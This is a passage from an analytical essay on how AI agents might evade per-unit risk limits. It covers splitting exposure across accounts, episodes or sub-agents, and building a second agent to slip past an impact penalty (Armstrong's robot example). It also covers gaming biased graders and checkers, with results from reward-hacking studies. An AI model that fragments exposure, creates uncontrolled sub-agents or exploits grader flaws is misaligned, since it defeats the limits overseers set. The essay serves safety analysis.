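They argue that AAA structured securities paid too little for the shared risk they carried. Other studies that Iannotta and colleagues cite found that some of these securities paid about 0.3 percentage points more than AAA corporate bonds. Both can be true. Under a ratings-based rule, a security can attract a bank by paying more than other AAA securities, even if the extra interest doesn't make up for the losses in a recession.

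### Sub-agents that run on the same model

If an AI agent splits an exposure among copies of itself, it may get correlated units without looking for them. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how often copies of one language model make the same mistake. Three copies read the opening of a game of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and had to infer which of two conventions a player used for hints. These are the results for players about whom the models had some evidence:

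| Model | One copy is wrong | All three are wrong | All three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini (OpenAI) | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

Opus made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but most of its errors were common to all its copies. Three copies of Opus protected against error about as well as 1.11 independent observers with the same accuracy. Letting the model reason for much longer didn't change this. A team of four different Claude models did slightly better, with a joint error rate of 7.5%.

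Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often models fail together.

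*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied six leading models that judged other models' answers. It found an error correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, whereas correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

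An overseer who measured the correlation between every pair of models could still underestimate how often they all fail. Suppose three units each fail half the time, and any two behave as if they were independent. All three may still fail together a quarter of the time, or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and tests 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, 5.2% of the total, while estimates based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1% to 2.3%. Chen attributes the gap to a common shock, meaning that some problems make every model fail at once.

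In Chen's tests, repeated attempts by one model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. If the 100 units above were sub-agents whose losses had these correlations, the standard deviation of their total loss would be about $8.90 for copies of one model and $6.50 for different models. Both are closer to the $10 under a common shock than to the $1 under independent losses.

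These figures are probably too high for most sub-agents, because the models in Chen's tests all answered the same questions. Sub-agents that manage different accounts receive different information, so they have fewer chances to make the same mistake. But a false price or a malicious instruction that reaches all of them would recreate the conditions of the tests. None of these studies measured financial losses, and their error rates were mostly well above 1%.

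Shared mistakes can make harm more or less likely. Beaumaster and Schrater give the example of two judgments that are each wrong 20% of the time. If harm occurs only when both are wrong, replacing independent errors with fully shared ones raises its probability from 4% to 20%. If one error is enough to cause harm, the same change lowers the probability from 36% to 20%. The capped penalty works like the second case, which is why the agent preferred a single bank.

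To estimate the correlation between sub-agents, an overseer needs to know which model and which information each one used, not just what it reported. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) proves that reports alone generally can't show whether they come from one source or several, since independent sources can produce identical reports. Bara also had a language model produce up to 32 reports on the same source and combined them as if they were independent. The resulting 95% interval contained the true value in 94% of cases with one report, but in only 26% with 32.

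## What changes when the agent can create its own episodes, accounts or sub-agents?

If the agent can create units, a per-unit threshold no longer limits its total exposure, because each new unit has its own allowance. The only remaining limits are the agent's resources and what it must give up to add another unit.

If a designer opens five accounts for the agent and caps exposure in each at $10,000, the agent's total exposure is capped at $50,000. If the agent can open accounts itself, its total exposure can grow with the money it has.

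Creating a new unit helps the agent if it resets the risk check but lets the agent keep its gains. Opening a second account does this, since the first one keeps earning interest. If the agent had to forfeit that interest, it would have little use for a second account. Episodes, accounts and sub-agents differ in what they reset and in what the agent must give up to create another.

### Episodes

An agent can use episodes as units only if it can end one early or start another. Any count kept within an episode resets to zero when the next one begins. An agent that ends an episode early loses the reward it could still have earned there and needs time to get going again.

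Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, trained agents under a limit of this kind in Craftax, a survival game in which agents gather resources, make tools and meet creatures. They trained separate agents on each of three kinds of violation. In No Killing, a violation is killing a harmless creature such as a cow, which is an easy source of food, although the agent could also farm. In Sustainability, each unit of wood taken beyond eight per episode is a violation. In Proportional Force, a violation is killing a hostile creature from more than five squares away.

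They compared four ways of training. One subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation and, in some versions, ends the episode after the first or the fourth. Another weighs violations against the game score and tries several weights. A third adjusts the penalty during training to hold the average number of violations per episode to a target. The last scores every episode on its own, with an allowance of *k* violations:

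$$u = \sigma\big(12\,(k + \tfrac{1}{2} - v)\big)\,R - v,$$

where *R* is the episode's game score, *v* is the number of violations and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. With an allowance of one and a game score of 34, an episode is worth 34 without a violation, about 33 with one and about −2 with two. The agent also sees its running totals for the episode, so it can tell how much of the allowance is left.

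The study comprised 183 training runs of a billion steps each, and about 2,400 test episodes for each version of the agent. These are the results on No Killing for three agents with similar game scores:

| | Allowance of one per episode | Average target of 0.5 | Fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game score | 34.2 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| Kills per 1,000 steps | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Episodes with at least one kill | 56% | 48% | 76% |
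| Episodes with more than one kill | 0.4% | 1.3% | 13.8% |
| Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes | 1.04 | 1.14 | 2.20 |

The agents with an allowance stayed within it in 99.6% of episodes and used it in more than half. The formula deducted 1 point for each kill, and each kill earned about 2.5 points in the game, so only the first kill was a net gain. On Sustainability, a violation earned only about 1.1 points. Singh and colleagues describe the allowance there as only lightly used, though agents exceeded it in 10% of episodes.

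A larger allowance didn't lead to proportionally more kills. When Singh and colleagues raised the allowance from one to two and then to four, the average number of kills in the worst tenth of episodes rose to 1.50 and then 2.10, and the game score did not improve. So an agent won't necessarily fill every unit to its cap. This agent did so at an allowance of one because most of the incentive was for the first kill.

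The count restarts with each episode, so the total grows with the number of episodes. Over the 2,400 test episodes, the agents with an allowance of one killed more than 1,300 creatures, although only about ten episodes broke the limit. Singh and colleagues chose a per-episode limit because good conduct in one episode doesn't undo harm in another. For the same reason, harm adds up across episodes, and the allowance doesn't limit the total. An average target wouldn't limit it either, since the total is the average times the number of episodes.

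The agents could in principle have made more episodes for themselves by dying, because an episode in Craftax ends when the character dies or time runs out. Each copy of the game ran for 4,096 steps in the test. At the average length of about 330 steps, that is room for 12 episodes and 12 permitted kills. An agent that died after every 100 steps would have had about 41 of each. But the agents had no reason to do this. A reset wipes out an agent's gains along with its violations, and training counted only the score within an episode, so an agent that died early would have lost the rest of that score and gained nothing from the next episode.

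### Rewards that lengthen or shorten episodes

An agent can still learn to change the length of its episodes for reasons unrelated to any limit. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, traced this to the sign of the reward per step. Once an episode has ended, the agent receives nothing more, so ending is worth zero. Going on indefinitely at a reward of *r* per step is worth

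$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99, that is 10 if each step earns 0.1, and −10 if each step loses 0.1. Unless other rewards outweigh it, the agent prolongs the episode in the first case and ends it as soon as possible in the second.

Kostrikov and colleagues studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. The agent's reward for each step is a classifier's score of how much the step resembles the expert's behaviour. One common scoring formula never gives a negative reward. In their smallest example, the expert takes one step to a middle state, then one to the goal. By their figures, an agent that steps back once and repeats the first move receives about 37% more reward than the expert, even though the step back scores nothing.

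The effect can look like successful learning. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with an untrained one that gave every step the same positive score. A simulated hopping robot still reached about a third of the expert's performance, because it had to stay upright to keep the episode going. On robot-arm tasks that called for speed, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

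Another formula can give positive or negative scores. Early in training, the classifier easily distinguishes the beginner from the expert, so most scores are negative, and agents commonly learn to end the episode early to avoid them. Kostrikov and colleagues propose also learning a score for the state after the end, so that ending is no longer worth zero by default.

None of these experiments included a risk threshold, but they show how an agent could collect extra allowances by accident. If the agent is penalized for each step, it learns to finish episodes quickly and so completes more of them in the same number of steps. Each new episode brings a new allowance, even though the agent has learned nothing about the limit. The sign of the reward also determines whether ending the episode punishes a violation, because the agent loses any points it still expected to earn but avoids any further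 penalties.

### Accounts and identities

Accounts are better than episodes for splitting exposure, because the agent's earnings carry over from one account to the next. The agent must be able to open another account, under a new name if the rule allows only one per customer. The exposure counted against the limit then starts again from zero. The agent has to pay whatever the provider charges and pass its identity checks.

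The theory of false-name bidding, where one bidder in an auction pretends to be several, explains when extra identities benefit a bidder. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) analyses auctions that sell several items at once and let people bid on combinations. It concentrates on the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which gives the items to the bidders who value them most and charges each winner the amount by which its presence reduces the value everyone else gets. If nobody can use a false name, no bidder in this auction can do better than to bid its true values.

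Suppose two items are for sale. One bidder values either item at $7 and the pair at $14. A rival wants only the pair and values it at $12. If the first bidder uses a single identity, it wins both items and pays $12, the value the rival would otherwise have received.

Now the first bidder splits its bid between two identities, each offering $7 for a different item. Both win. Without the first identity, the rival would have won the pair, for a value of $12. With it, the only other winner is the second identity, which gets a value of $7. The first identity pays the difference of $5, and the second pays $5 by the same calculation. The total is $10, so splitting saves $2, and a second identity is worth having if it costs less than $2.

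The bidder saves money because the auction treats the second identity as an independent bidder who benefits from the first one's presence. The saving disappears if the rival is also willing to buy the items separately at $6 each. A bidder with one identity still pays $12, and a bidder with two pays $6 for each item, which is also $12 in total.

Yokoo and colleagues prove a general condition under which extra identities never pay. Let *U*(*Y*) be the highest total value that the items can produce for a group of bidders *Y*. Extra identities bring no gain if, whenever *Y* is part of a larger group *Z*, adding further bidders *W* satisfies

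$$U(Z \cup W) - U(Z) \le U(Y \cup W) - U(Y).$$

The condition means that newcomers never add more value to a larger group than to a smaller one. The first example violates it because one $7 identity adds nothing when only the rival is present, since the pair is still worth most to the rival, but raises the total from $12 to $14 when the other identity is also present. The condition holds, for instance, in an auction of identical items if each additional item is worth no more to a bidder than the one before.

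Yokoo and colleagues prove that any auction that always gives the items to those who value them most has cases in which a bidder gains by using a false name or misstating its values. They regard false names as a restricted form of collusion that is easier to carry out, because another e-mail address is cheap. Using a false name also requires no partner.

The theory is about prices, but the agent with $50,000 faces a cap, so its gain from another identity doesn't depend on anyone else's bids. It only has to compare what one more account would earn with what the account would cost. Yokoo and colleagues also don't explain how a bidder would find the right false names. In their example, the bidder needed to know what its rival wanted to work out the saving.

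### Sub-agents

Many AI systems now have a main agent, or orchestrator, that splits a task among sub-agents. If a limit on steps, spending or risk applies to each sub-agent separately, every new sub-agent starts with a fresh allowance, and the orchestrator still receives the results. How much an extra sub-agent counts against the orchestrator depends on how the developers measure the work.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, describes how the company trained a model to create sub-agents and give them tasks. Only the orchestrator, the model that assigns the tasks, learned during training. The sub-agents were frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training method treated their answers as part of the environment. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator because a wrong final answer doesn't show which agent made the mistake.

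The reward for each attempt had three terms:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term measures whether the system solved the task well. Moonshot added the other two because an orchestrator that was free to create sub-agents tended to do all the work alone, a failure that *Kimi K2.5* calls serial collapse. The first term counters this by rewarding the creation of sub-agents.

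Rewarding the orchestrator for creating sub-agents can cause a different failure, in which it creates many of them without meaningfully dividing the task. *Kimi K2.5* calls this "spurious parallelism" and classes it as reward hacking. The middle term is meant to prevent it by rewarding the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that eventually only performance on the task counted.

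*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists the same behaviour among five recurring failures in training such systems. Another of the five is a similar failure at the level of single actions, where agents make many redundant tool calls if developers reward successful ones.

This is fairly close to fragmentation, since the orchestrator adds sub-agents to raise its score. But it gains a bonus for the number of sub-agents, not room for more exposure, and that affects which remedy works. Rewarding completed subtasks discourages creating sub-agents that have nothing to do. When an orchestrator splits an exposure, every sub-agent has real work, such as managing $10,000, so all of them could finish their tasks and earn that reward too.

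Serial collapse shows that an orchestrator able to create units may still not do so. Moonshot needed more than the bonus to change this. It also built tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searches across many independent sources, without telling the model to divide them. How often an untrained agent tries dividing a task depends on how it explores. During training, the number of sub-agents working in parallel rose gradually along with accuracy.

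### Counting only the longest branch

Moonshot limited each attempt by what it calls critical steps. An attempt consists of stages, and in each stage *t* the orchestrator acts and may start a group of sub-agents that work at the same time. Only the slowest member of the group counts:

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t} \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big).$$

According to Kimi's announcement of the model, the system can run up to 100 sub-agents and finish up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, measured by how long the user waits.

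Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Coordination*, place a measure of total work beside it. They add up the steps of all the sub-agents instead of taking the maximum:

$$\text{total steps} = \sum_{t} \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \sum_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big).$$

The speedup here is the total number of steps divided by the number of critical steps. Suppose a task takes 300 steps, and the orchestrator needs one step to start a group of sub-agents.

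| How the system does the work | Critical steps | Total steps | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 300 | 300 | 1.0 |
| Three sub-agents, 100 steps each | 101 | 301 | 3.0 |
| Three sub-agents with 10, 10 and 280 steps | 281 | 301 | 1.1 |
| Thirty sub-agents, 100 steps each | 101 | 3,001 | 29.7 |

The last row has ten times the work of the second but the same number of critical steps. *Kimi K2.5* points out that extra subtasks bring little benefit under this measure unless they shorten the longest branch. They also add no critical steps, as long as none of them becomes the longest branch. If each sub-agent may risk up to $10,000, thirty of them can risk $300,000 with no more critical steps than three would take. In the unit-cost formula, *k* is then close to zero, so an orchestrator that earns anything from the extra exposure has a reason to create the sub-agents.

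Moonshot already sets some limits for each agent separately. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the main agent can take at most 15 steps and each sub-agent at most 100, according to the announcement. A main agent with ten sub-agents can therefore use up to 1,015 steps in total. Moonshot wants the system to split its work this way, and a step of web research puts little at risk. If the limits were on spending instead of steps, they would be a per-unit threshold over which the agent has boundary control.

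The speedup has the opposite flaw, since it improves when sub-agents duplicate work. Wu and colleagues warn that redundant sub-agents can inflate it, and they read it together with accuracy, critical steps and the total amount of text processed. In LEAD-RL, their training method, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Unlike Moonshot, they train the sub-agents too. A separate model judges each sub-agent's report, and a helpful report isn't penalized when the final answer is wrong. They also scale down each sub-agent's update when there are more sub-agents, so that creating more doesn't automatically strengthen the combined update.

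On BrowseComp, LEAD-RL reached an accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 71.0% for a version that gave all agents the same credit. Critical steps per question fell 24.5%, from 323 to 244. Multiplying critical steps by the average speedup, which was 1.39 for the same-credit version and 1.71 for LEAD-RL, gives a rough estimate of total work. That fell only from about 450 steps to about 420, so most of the improvement in critical steps seems to come from running more of the work in parallel. A designer who looked only at critical steps would have overestimated the reduction in total work.

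Measuring total work doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to limit it. Under LEAD-RL, a superfluous sub-agent lowers the orchestrator's reward only if it makes the answer worse. Other designs do penalize superfluous sub-agents. *COLLATOR* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the number of agents, their dependencies and the depth of the arrangement, and adds a bonus for economical use of the sub-agents' text. *E³-Orch* (2026) trains its orchestrator to perform well at a low execution cost. Such penalties would discourage useless sub-agents more than profitable ones. If a sub-agent costs $1 to run and earns $200 by managing another $10,000, the orchestrator will still create it.

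### Sub-agents that escape the check altogether

So far, every new unit has faced the same check as the old one, but some proposed safety rules check only the original agent. One example is an impact penalty, a term in the reward that discourages an agent from changing the world too much or gaining too much power. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) that an agent can often get round such a penalty by building a second agent.

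The main target is a penalty based on attainable utility, which means how well the agent could pursue various other goals if it switched to them. In one version, the penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

$$\sum_i \big|\, Q_{R_i}(s, a) - Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing) \,\big|,$$

where ∅ stands for doing nothing and *Q* is the reward that the agent could expect if it pursued goal *R*ᵢ from then on. An action that suddenly puts many goals within the agent's reach suggests a gain in power, so it receives a large penalty.

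Armstrong's clearest example is in *Appendix*, an earlier post. A robot has to press a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor give any robot that enters them the permanent ability to teleport, which stands for becoming very powerful. The penalty depends on how quickly the robot could reach a red button that it can get to only by teleporting. To avoid the penalty, the robot zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves away from an alcove.

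If there are parts nearby, the robot has a better option:

1. It builds a second robot without changing its own distance from the nearest alcove. Its own ability to reach the red button stays the same, so there is no penalty.
2. It gives the second robot the task of pressing the blue button, and from then on does nothing.
3. The second robot enters an alcove, teleports to the blue button and presses it. The first robot collects the reward.

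Building the robot is worthwhile if walking would take at least three turns longer. The penalty stays at zero throughout, even though the new robot can go anywhere. Under a per-unit threshold, each new account can hold at most $10,000, but this rule places no separate limit on the new unit, so one extra unit is enough.

If the first robot could order the second to press the red button, that would count as the first robot's own ability, and the penalty would rise. To avoid this, the first robot has to give up some control, for instance by programming the second robot in advance and making the program hard to change. An orchestrator under a per-sub-agent limit doesn't have to give up control, since it can direct all its sub-agents and still pass every check.

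Armstrong also finds that the trick lets an agent gain more power than the penalty was meant to allow, but not lose more. If the first robot gives its only pair of legs to the second, it loses the ability to reach the red button, and a penalty on lost abilities applies. The first robot can avoid that by keeping the second under its command, but then the second robot's abilities count as its own. Penalties meant to preserve an agent's options are therefore harder to evade this way than penalties meant to limit its power.

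These are planning examples on small grids, with a robot that already knows how everything works. Armstrong acknowledges that in a realistic setting the second agent would have to satisfy many more constraints at once. The reply is that a capable agent would also have many more actions to choose from, and would only have to reduce the penalty. A commenter on the earlier post called the problem the main open challenge for impact measures.

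The designer could include the sub-agent's abilities in the penalty, but would first have to define what counts as a sub-agent. Armstrong imagines that the robot sets a boulder rolling towards the blue button instead of building a second robot. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could do if it had a different goal, and the same is largely true of a machine programmed to follow a fixed path. Similarly, adding up an agent's exposure across all its units requires first establishing which units belong to it.

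## Can trial and error find the strategy?

An agent easily discovers splitting by trial and error if each extra unit brings its own reward. If the reward comes only once the whole exposure is in place, an agent acting at random may never receive it.

### Two payoff structures

In the running example, each full account earns $200 a year, so the agent can learn the split one account at a time instead of having to discover all five at once.

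Now suppose the bank pays $1,000 a year to customers whose accounts hold $50,000 in total, and nothing to anyone else. Five full accounts earn as much as before, but fewer than five earn nothing. The best policy is the same, but the agent gets no sign of it until it fills all five accounts in a single rollout.

Suppose an untrained agent fills each of the five accounts with a probability of 5%, independently of the others. It fills at least one in 23% of rollouts. It fills all five with a probability of

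$$0.05^5 \approx 0.00000031,$$

or about 3 in 10 million rollouts. If the training method compares rollouts in groups of 16, about one group in 200,000 contains a success. At 48 groups per training step, the first success would take about 4,200 steps on average.

| Chance of filling each account | Groups of 16 with at least one full account | Groups of 16 with all five in one rollout |
|---|---|---|
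| 5% | 98% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 1 in 6,250 |
| 20% | over 99.9% | 1 in 196 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 2 in 5 |

The average push that training gives to each decision shows the same gap. Let *q* be the probability of filling an account. A policy usually adjusts the log-odds of a choice, and the expected reward rises with the log-odds for one account at a rate of

$$200\,q(1-q) \quad \text{if each account pays,} \qquad 1000\,q^5(1-q) \quad \text{if only all five pay.}$$

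At 5%, the second rate is 32,000 times smaller. In practice, almost every step would give the agent no push, and the rare exceptions would give it a strong one.

These figures assume that the agent decides about each account separately. If it sometimes plans to divide the money, it makes all five deposits as part of the same plan. If such a plan appeared in one rollout in 10,000, one group in 625 would contain a success. A language model that already knows the strategy may therefore not have to discover it by chance.

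### When no rollout succeeds

A common version of the group comparison is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which divides the gap between each reward *r*ᵢ and the group's average by the standard deviation of the rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}.$$

A group in which all 16 rewards are zero therefore produces no update. A rollout that fills four of the five accounts gets the same reward as a rollout that fills none.

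*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a run that stalled in this way. The model answered open-ended questions and earned the main reward only if its answer matched the reference exactly. With four attempts per question, that reward stayed at zero for several hundred steps. After a switch to partial credit for matching words, the reward reached 0.23 by step 5. According to the paper, sparse rewards also cause trouble for other methods, such as REINFORCE, which makes no update when the return is zero.

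Having some empty groups does little harm. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that 18% of its groups of eight earned no reward. Such groups waste computation, but the model can still learn from the others. If an agent needs all five accounts, however, almost all of its groups are empty at first.

### Penalties that stop the search

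Partial splitting may also lose money. If each account after the first costs $50 and the agent is rewarded only for depositing the full $50,000, it loses $50, $100 or $150 by filling two, three or four accounts. Training then makes extra deposits less likely. If the probability of filling each account falls from 5% to 1%, the agent fills all five in an average of one in 10 billion rollouts.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) illustrates this with an *N* by *N* grid called "deep sea". The agent starts in the top-left corner and drops one row per step, moving either left or right. To reach a chest in the bottom-right corner, it has to move right every time, and each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/*N*. If the chest holds a treasure worth 1, the penalties for the whole trip add up to only 1% of the treasure's value. But until the agent has found the treasure, moving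 left looks best everywhere, as *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) points out. An agent that moves at random needs about 2^*N* episodes to reach the chest, or about a million on a 20 by 20 grid. An agent that plans ahead to reach cells it hasn't tried needs at most *N* episodes, or 20 on the same grid.

A fine for exceeding the threshold can have a similar effect, because an agent that is still learning will sometimes deposit too much. Suppose accounts are free, each full one pays $200 and the fine is $5,000. Trying to fill another account is then profitable only if the agent overshoots the limit less than 4% of the time, or less than 0.4% if the fine is $50,000. So a larger fine leaves the best policy unchanged but makes it harder to learn. The agent could still aim lower, since accounts of $8,000 earn $160 each and leave room for error, so a heavy fine might lead to more and smaller accounts.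 If the rule blocks oversized deposits instead of fining them, the agent loses nothing by overshooting.

Agents trained to avoid rare large losses can become too cautious to find a policy that their limit permits. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) tested this in a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route had a cost of 2, or 20 if a guard was present, and the long route always had a cost of 4. The agent had to keep its average cost in the worst 5% of episodes below 5, which was possible only on the long route. A standard risk-averse agent learned the long route in six of ten runs when a guard was present in 15% of episodes, and in three of ten when a guard was present in 10%. It could get stuck taking neither route, which McCarthy and colleagues attribute to overestimating the cost of the long one.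 When they had the agent explore as if uncertain actions were better and safer than it estimated, it found the long route in all ten runs with a guard in 15% of episodes, and in eight of ten with a guard in 10%.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found another cause in a similar maze. One algorithm learned only from the worst 5% of episodes. After about ten rounds, the agent had avoided both routes in most of these. The algorithm therefore ignored the episodes that reached the goal safely, even when they made up as much as half of the total. Relaxing the risk level early in training solved the problem.

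In both mazes, the limit covered the whole episode, and the agents missed the safe policy. The same caution could keep an agent from discovering that splitting works. If so, the remedies would also help it find splitting.

### Partial credit, varied tasks and bonuses

Developers often want agents to learn tasks they can't yet do, and the methods for teaching those tasks can also make splitting easier to find. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used a family of programming puzzles in a language they had invented. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. The researchers trained it on 48 puzzles per step, with 16 rollouts per puzzle.

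When only complete solutions earned a reward, the model learned nothing. When it earned credit for each test its program passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with complete solutions still extremely rare. Sun and colleagues then continued training this model, again rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps it solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, eventually reaching nearly 100%.

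All-or-nothing rewards should produce a long plateau followed by a jump. With 768 rollouts per step, a success rate of one in 10,000 produces a rewarded rollout about every 13 steps, and each one makes the next a little more likely. Several hundred steps with little or no sign of fragmentation are therefore weak evidence that an agent won't find it. On a harder family of puzzles, however, partial credit never led to a complete solution.

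Varied tasks can provide the intermediate steps without any partial credit. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed tasks in which a model has to get *L* steps right in a row and earns a reward only for the final answer. They show that the push towards better behaviour is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta),$$

where Δ is roughly the probability of getting one step right. This has the same form as the rate for five accounts above. Short tasks provide a usable push early on, which raises Δ, and longer tasks then come within reach.

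Huang and colleagues also trained language models to multiply numbers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned three- and four-digit multiplication to over 90% accuracy within 100 steps. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. On training mixtures with small gaps between lengths, such as every length from three to nine digits, the models progressed from one length to the next. With large gaps, such as three, six and nine digits, progress stalled for long periods and accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, learned five- and six-digit multiplication directly.

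The same could happen with the accounts. Suppose some training tasks give a reward at $20,000, others at $30,000, and so on. At a 5% chance per account, the agent fills two accounts in one rollout in 400, so about one group in 25 contains a success on the easiest task. If learning that task raises the chance of filling each account to 50%, the agent fills all five in one rollout in 32. A developer who varied the amounts for unrelated reasons would have made the full split learnable.

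Training on easier tasks first helps only if they teach a skill the harder task needs. Sun and colleagues compared two intermediate sets of puzzles of similar difficulty. Training on the set that involved matching patterns, as the target puzzles did, led to near-complete mastery of the target puzzles. The other set involved comparing numbers and didn't help much. Practice at dividing research among sub-agents might therefore do little to teach a model to divide an exposure.

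A bonus for trying new actions can make up for the missing reward. If each extra account costs $50 and brings an exploration bonus of $60, the agent gains $10 by opening a second account, even if splitting pays off only with all five. Moonshot gave Kimi K2.5's orchestrator such a bonus for creating sub-agents because it otherwise tended to work alone.

### Biases that a model never exploited

Experiments on biased graders show how much the rarity of a behaviour can matter. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built CHERRL, a test environment where they could plant a known bias in the grader. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, instruction following and healthcare questions. A larger model graded each answer against a list of criteria, and a second copy of that model added a bonus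 of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. Wang and colleagues counted the bias as exploited once the biased score had diverged from the original score and the feature was common in high-scoring answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Step at which exploitation began: instructions | Step at which exploitation began: healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
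| Phrases of blessing | never | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | never |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model missed two of the eight biases because the behaviour was too rare in those tasks, and that it might have found them with much longer training. The table partly supports this explanation, because the model exploited each of the two biases on the other set of tasks. When asked, it also produced blessings in 99% of trials and the format in 66%. But Wang and colleagues didn't test the explanation by making the behaviours more common or extending the training.

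Within each set of tasks, the model also began exploiting a bias earlier when the feature it favored was relatively more common in good answers, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the good work. Self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, took the model longest to exploit. An agent that has legitimate reasons to open several accounts, such as diversification, would similarly start splitting its exposure sooner.

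Larger bonuses led to earlier exploitation, but not in proportion to their size. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 brought exploitation of the word bias on healthcare forward from step 133 to step 70, and of the format bias on instructions from step 316 to step 262. None of these biases required several coordinated actions, so the CHERRL results are closer to an agent finding a second account than to one finding five at once.

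### How common a behaviour has to be

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, did vary how common the behaviours were. They studied 14 kinds of junk answer, such as a lone curly bracket, that some AI graders accept as correct solutions to maths problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model naturally gave such answers only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. Over 300 training steps against a vulnerable grader, the model gave five such answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it.

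Lyu and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on data in which each kind of junk answer made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They trained these copies against four graders and counted how often each kind took hold. At 0.3%, none took hold in 112 combinations of run and kind. Two did at 1.2%, and seven did at 4%.

They could also predict which kind of junk answer the model would exploit first. For each kind, they multiplied how often the starting model gave it by how often the grader accepted it. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. The grader's acceptance rate alone predicted the right kind in six runs, and the model's rate alone in only two. Each kind had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers before it took hold, so a single lucky find was not enough. In the main runs, no kind that started with fewer than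 about 1.9 rewarded answers per step took hold within 300 steps.

At 256 rollouts per step, the mark of 1.9 rollouts is about 0.75%. To fill all five accounts that often, an agent would have to fill each one about 38% of the time. If it filled each one only 5% of the time, it would fill all five about 24,000 times less often than the mark. If each full account were rewarded separately, however, the same 5% would produce about 58 rewarded rollouts per step, each with at least one full account. The mark is only a rough guide because it comes from one small model in short training runs on single answers, and longer training could pick up rarer behaviour.

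Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Early in training, the graders accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and almost two-thirds of the answers to easy ones. A rewarded junk answer to a hard problem was therefore further above its group's average reward, and GRPO reinforced it about 2.6 times as strongly. By the same logic, a rollout that splits the exposure would be furthest above its group's average on tasks that the agent can rarely complete within the limit.

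### Slow learners

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes how hard it can be to produce exploits even when a developer wants them. The group collected about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed checker, which accepted wrong solutions that used the exploit, and the problem descriptions hinted at the flaws. A secure checker identified the correct solutions.

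EleutherAI mostly trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and tried many training variations. The models learned to exploit the checkers very slowly, if at all, unless instructed to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure checkers' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even that gap overstated how much the model exploited the checkers, because it included honest attempts that were faulty but passed weak tests.

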